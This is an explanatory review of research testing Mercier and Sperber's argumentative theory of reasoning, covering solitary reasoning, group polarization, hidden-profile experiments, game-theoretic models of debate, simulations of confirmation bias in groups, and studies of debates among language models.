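Political scientists have found that public deliberation sometimes improves people's judgments and sometimes makes them worse. Mercier and Landemore (2012) claim in *Reasoning Is for Arguing* that the argumentative theory predicts both results.

Their explanation depends on a narrow definition of deliberation. People deliberate only if they use reasoning to find and evaluate arguments both for and against a claim, which takes at least two opinions. One person makes an argument, someone with a different opinion examines it and replies, and the first person examines the reply. People who think alone and look only for reasons that support their own view are reasoning but not deliberating. The same is true of a group whose members all agree, since nobody has a motive to find fault with the arguments.

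This definition could make the theory hard to refute, because whenever a group went wrong, a defender could say its members hadn't really evaluated one another's arguments. To test the prediction fairly, researchers have to find out who disagrees with whom before the discussion starts.

### Thinking alone

In experiments that the psychologist Abraham Tesser reviewed in 1978, people who simply spent time thinking about something on their own often ended up with a more extreme version of the attitude they already had. In other experiments, solitary reasoning made people overconfident. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff (1980) asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and write down reasons before saying how sure they were. Their confidence matched their accuracy better when they wrote a reason against their answer, but not when they wrote one in favour of it. This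 suggests that they had already thought of the reasons in favour.

Both results fit the theory, but only the overconfidence result shows a mistake. Someone whose attitude was right to begin with may move closer to the truth as it becomes more extreme. The clearest evidence that solitary reasoning can reduce accuracy is still the experiment by Trouche and colleagues, in which people justified their quick answers to syllogisms and more of them abandoned a right answer than found one.

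Mercier and Landemore accept that people can deliberate alone if they make a real effort to argue from another point of view. The harmful effects of solitary thought shrink or disappear when people do this. People also get better at arguing from another point of view after hearing others disagree, so a procedure that includes private reflection might work better if it follows a debate.

### Groups that already agree

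After discussing an issue, members of a like-minded group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with, an effect called group polarization. One explanation is that they hear new arguments for their shared view. Another, called social comparison, is that they learn where the others stand and want to seem at least as committed.

The explanation based on arguments does not require anyone to judge badly. Suppose four friends support a new tram line. Each knows two reasons for it that the others haven't thought of, and all four know the same reason against it. If each reason in favour doubles the odds that the line is worth building and the reason against halves them, a friend who started at even odds will be at 2 to 1 (67%) before they talk. Afterwards, everyone knows eight reasons in favour and one against, which brings the odds to 128 to 1 (more than 99%).

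The friends may be right to be so sure, but if they looked only for reasons in favour, they may have missed seven more reasons against the line, which would bring the odds back to even. A like-minded group therefore moves away from the truth when its shared view is wrong, and its members can't tell from the discussion whether that view is wrong.

In a 1986 review of the research, the psychologist Daniel Isenberg concluded that social comparison and persuasive arguments both contribute to polarization, but that arguments tend to have the larger effect. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* defends the stronger claim that arguments are sufficient to explain polarization. It replies to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that the desire to compare well with others motivates the shift and that arguments only make it easier.

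The two explanations make opposite predictions for a group split into two equal camps. The camps should move apart if members want to stand out as loyal to their own side, but closer together if members respond to arguments, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. This is good evidence that people listen to opposing arguments, but it doesn't show that their views became more accurate.

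New arguments only partly explain why discussion makes views more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their own view and how often they heard the others'. Stating a view repeatedly made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. People who agree may therefore become more confident during a long discussion just by repeating points, without gaining any further reason to be.

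Outside the laboratory, people often choose company that agrees with them. Mercier and Landemore cite a 2003 study by Hansen in which people received information about a political issue before a weekend of organised deliberation. When participants discussed the issue with family and friends, they mostly learned more facts that supported their own position. During the weekend, when they met people who disagreed, they learned more facts that supported the other side.

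Mercier and Landemore suggest polling a group before it talks. If everyone agrees, the group could skip the discussion or appoint a devil's advocate to argue the other side. Skipping the discussion would prevent polarization, but would be a mistake if the members agree only because each is missing part of the evidence.

### Facts that nobody mentions

Psychologists study this situation with a "hidden profile", a problem in which the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members of a group. For example, three people have to choose between two job candidates, Alice and Bella. Alice has six strengths and Bella has four. All three know Bella's four strengths, but each knows only two of Alice's, and no two people know the same one. So each person sees four strengths in Bella and two in Alice, and prefers Bella. If they pooled what they know, they would see that Alice is better.

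The group probably won't pool what its members know. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a strength of Bella's, which three people know, has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of coming up. A strength of Alice's, which only one person knows, has a 40% chance. On average the group will hear about 3.1 of Bella's strengths and 2.4 of Alice's, so the discussion will seem to confirm that Bella is better, even though nobody has hidden anything on purpose.

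Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced this kind of experiment in 1985, using groups of students who had to choose among three candidates for student body president. When every member had all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when the facts were scattered among the members. In one version, members disagreed at the start, mostly about which of the two weaker candidates to choose, and discussion still rarely led them to the best one. Disagreement helps only if somebody argues for the right answer or for something that leads to it.

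Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-five years of hidden profile studies*. Groups whose facts were scattered among their members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They also mentioned far more of the facts everyone knew than of the facts only one person knew. Groups that brought up more of the scattered facts made better decisions.

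These results are compatible with the claim that people are good judges of arguments, because listeners can't judge an argument they never hear. But they count against relying on discussion alone to bring out the best arguments. Myside bias probably makes the problem worse. Someone who prefers Bella but knows two good things about Alice has no reason to mention them if they want to persuade the others to choose Bella. Groups could reduce the problem by collecting every fact in writing before anyone states a preference.

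### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

Mercier expects discussion to work best when everyone wants the right answer. Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) used game theory in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* to examine what happens when people want the truth but also dislike changing their minds.

In their model, two people debate a set of statements, and a "position" says which of the statements are true. If the statements are that a suspect was in Leeds on Friday and that she is innocent, there are four possible positions. The argument "she was in Leeds, so she is innocent" rules out the position that she was in Leeds and is guilty. A debater who held that position has to switch to one that is still possible, changing their mind about as few statements as they can.

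The main analysis uses three statements, which allow eight positions, one of them true. The debaters start from random positions. At each step, a randomly chosen debater makes an argument, and the debate may then end by chance. In the basic version, no argument rules out the true position, so neither debater lies or reasons badly. They differ only in which valid arguments they choose.

A strategy is a rule for choosing premises and conclusions. Each can come from what the debater believes, what the debater rejects, what the opponent believes or what the opponent rejects, which gives 16 combinations. A debater can also refuse to take part. Handfield and colleagues group the most important strategies as follows:

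- **Bold** debaters argue from one person's beliefs to a conclusion that the same person rejects. Each argument forces somebody to change their mind, unless they already hold the true position.
- **Conservative** debaters also use only one person's beliefs, but choose arguments that can never force that person to change their mind.
- **Compromising** debaters combine both people's beliefs, for example by arguing from something they believe to something their opponent believes. Such an argument forces them to change their mind only if they reject its conclusion.

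A debater's payoff is

*u* = *wv* − *d*,

where *v* is the number of true beliefs they hold at the end, *d* is the number of times they changed their mind about a statement, and *w* is how much they value a true belief. If someone gains one true belief by changing their mind three times, the payoff changes by 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 when *w* is 2.5, and by 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 when *w* is 4.5.

Handfield and colleagues looked for equilibria, in which neither debater could do better by changing strategy alone. When the chance of continuing after each step is 80% and *w*, which measures how much the debaters care about the truth, is 2.5, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both compromised, but each is tempted to be conservative, and in equilibrium at least one refuses to debate. Their beliefs then stay as accurate as random guesses. When *w* is 4.5, one debater can be bold while the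 other compromises and leaves most of the disruptive work to their partner. The pair ends up somewhat less accurate than two bold debaters. It is best for both to be bold only when they care a great deal about the truth (*w* = 9.5).

Caring more about the truth can sometimes make debaters' beliefs less accurate, though. For some values of *w*, no pair of fixed strategies is stable, so each debater has to choose at random among several. These random choices are stable only if each debater makes the other indifferent between the available strategies. When debaters value truth more, the strategies that lead to it become more attractive. The opponent then has to counter those strategies more often to restore the indifference, which can leave both debaters less accurate. This happens only in a narrow range of cases, and real people probably do not randomise so precisely.

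Handfield and colleagues also considered debaters who sometimes accept an invalid argument. If that argument rules out the true position, the debaters can't return to it, and further arguments may take them even further away. In a long debate, the bold strategy does worse than strategies that eventually run out of arguments, and over much of the range they studied, the debaters do best not to debate at all. Real people can reconsider an argument they once accepted, so the model exaggerates the damage, but it shows how a long exchange can do harm even when both people want the truth.

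The model also leaves out the motive Mercier and Sperber emphasise most, the benefit of convincing other people. Its debaters do not care what their opponent ends up believing. Conflicts of interest may be more serious in real debates, where a salesperson or a politician wants to convince people and can also lie.

### Can bias help a group learn?

Mercier and Sperber think myside bias helps groups by dividing the work, as when two engineers each look for the merits of their own bridge design. The philosopher Uwe Peters argues on similar grounds that scientists determined to confirm a conclusion can make science as a whole more reliable. In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) tested a related idea with computer simulations.

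Each simulated group must find out which of two slot-machine arms pays off more often. Arm A pays off 49.9% of the time and arm B 50%. In every round, each learner pulls the arm it currently rates higher 1,000 times and reports the result to the others. The problem is hard because B pays off on average only once more than A per 1,000 pulls, while chance typically shifts the total by about 16. Groups fail when a run of bad luck leads everyone to give up on B, because nobody then collects the evidence that would correct the mistake.

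Gabriel and O'Connor added bias by having learners sometimes ignore results that surprised them. A learner works out the probability λ that it would have given to another learner's result, based on its own past data, and accepts the result with probability

*p* = λ*ᵗ*,

where *t* is the strength of the bias. If *t* is zero, the learner accepts everything. If λ is 0.1, the learner accepts the result 56% of the time when *t* is 0.25, 32% when *t* is 0.5 and 18% when *t* is 0.75. Learners always accept their own results.

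In simulations of 1,000 groups per setting, stronger bias led more groups to agree on the better arm. Biased learners who preferred B were slower to give it up, so the group tested both arms for longer. However, all the unbiased groups had agreed by round 10,000, while a few of the groups with the strongest bias still had not by round 30,000. A group that has to act soon may therefore do better without the bias.

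The benefit turned into harm when learners rejected surprising results completely. In earlier simulations by Gabriel and O'Connor, learners discarded any result whose probability fell below a fixed threshold. Some learners then settled permanently on A because they ignored all the evidence that could have changed their minds, and the groups split into camps that never agreed. Even a small chance of accepting unwelcome evidence is enough to bring a group together eventually.

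Other models also suggest that bias has limited benefits. *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020) describes a network that can't reach consensus once bias passes a threshold, because some members become isolated. In *Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (2022), biased people never learn the truth in the long run, although some partisanship helps the group. The philosopher Kevin Zollman found in a simulation that biased scientists can outperform unbiased ones, but small changes in who communicates with whom can turn an excellent community into an abysmal one.

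These simulations provide less support for the argumentative theory than they seem to. Gabriel and O'Connor's learners exchange data, not arguments, and their bias affects how they evaluate what others report, whereas the bias that Mercier and Sperber describe mainly affects how people produce arguments. The simulations therefore show only that stubborn listeners can help a group. Gabriel and O'Connor also cite work showing that groups get the same benefit from communicating less or using different search strategies. The benefit comes from having somebody keep testing each option, which a group could arrange without bias by assigning people to options.

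### Debates between language models

Language models let researchers run comparisons that would be difficult with people, such as a debate among four copies of the same reasoner. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, a master's thesis at the University of Bath, Pecher (2026) used language models to test the argumentative theory directly. Four different models answered 100 questions about common misconceptions, criticised one another's answers and revised their own over four rounds. Pecher told the critics to look for flaws, to match the theory's prediction that listeners are demanding.

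The group's accuracy improved over the rounds, but it did not improve in this way when the critics supplied irrelevant text, each model revised alone, or four copies of one model debated. Pecher concludes that debate helps because the models differ and exchange real criticism, as the theory predicts.

Some of the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. On ten questions that Pecher examined closely, the models gave 14 more right answers out of 160 in the debate than when revising alone, but the largest model gave seven fewer. Pecher also counted how often criticism supported the right answer. The figures in the thesis imply that models were right about 90% of the time after such criticism and 53% after other criticism. But critics and debaters both tend to be right on easy questions, so this difference doesn't show that the criticism changed any answers. Pecher ran each debate only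 three times and did no significance tests.

In a later test, Pecher had eight fixed critics question one model at a time. Over five rounds, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 went from 51% to 77%, while the 27-billion-parameter version stayed at about 73%. The critics included much larger models, so the small model may have been persuaded by good reasons or may just have adopted their answers. To tell which, Pecher would have needed to include critics that gave answers without reasons, as Claidière and colleagues did in their comparison with people.

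Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that debate between different models often made their answers less accurate. They put three models in each group and compared the majority's answer before and after two rounds of debate. They tested seven kinds of mixed group on three sets of questions, and accuracy fell in 15 of the 21 comparisons, in the worst case from 40% to 28%. Models switched from a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse, and telling them that only correct answers would earn a reward didn't prevent this.

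The two studies' results differ partly because they measured different things. If three of five models are right before a debate and all five are right afterwards, average accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority is right both times. Pecher tracked individual models and would count this as a gain, while Wynn and colleagues would not. The instructions also differed. Wynn and colleagues asked models to treat the others' reasoning as "additional advice", which may have encouraged models to defer to the others. The instructions may have contributed to the frequent drops in accuracy after debate, but neither difference fully explains them.

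In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debate with a simple vote among five copies of a model. Across seven sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72% accuracy alone, 74% in the best form of debate and 77% when the copies voted without debating. For Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62%, 70% and 72%. Debate was better than a single copy, but most of the gain came from having several answers to combine.

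Choi and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, debate leaves the average belief in the right answer unchanged. For example, suppose each model gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the wrong answer a weight of 2, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. After hearing another model's answer, it adds 1 to the weight of that answer. If the other model is right, which happens 60% of the time, its chance of being right rises to 4/6. Otherwise it falls to 3/6. The average is

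0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

which is where it started. The models in this proof count answers and ignore the reasons for them, so right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. The proof therefore shows that debate is no help without a truth advantage, and leaves open whether there is one. When Choi and colleagues changed the procedure so that right answers had more influence, debate did improve accuracy.

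More capable models seem to resist a mistaken majority better. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that when the majority had the wrong answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right one 34% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time. When models started in a correct majority, they ended up right more than 97% of the time. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) concludes that debate can expose errors but can also suppress a correct minority. Most of the models in these studies are small or no longer current, and stronger ones may resist better.

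Pecher suggests that the results show argumentative reasoning to be "universally favourable" and not a quirk of human evolution. That goes well beyond the evidence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including many arguments, so they may have copied human habits of debate. Even if they reason better in groups, this can't show why humans evolved to reason.

The failures are just as hard to apply to people, because developers train many models to be agreeable, and a model that drops a right answer when the others disagree lacks the vigilance that Mercier and Sperber attribute to human listeners. The experiments are more useful for showing which parts of a procedure matter. A group of near-identical reasoners gains little from talking, and a group whose members defer to the majority can lose right answers. Both could happen in a human group, but only experiments with people can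 show how often they do.
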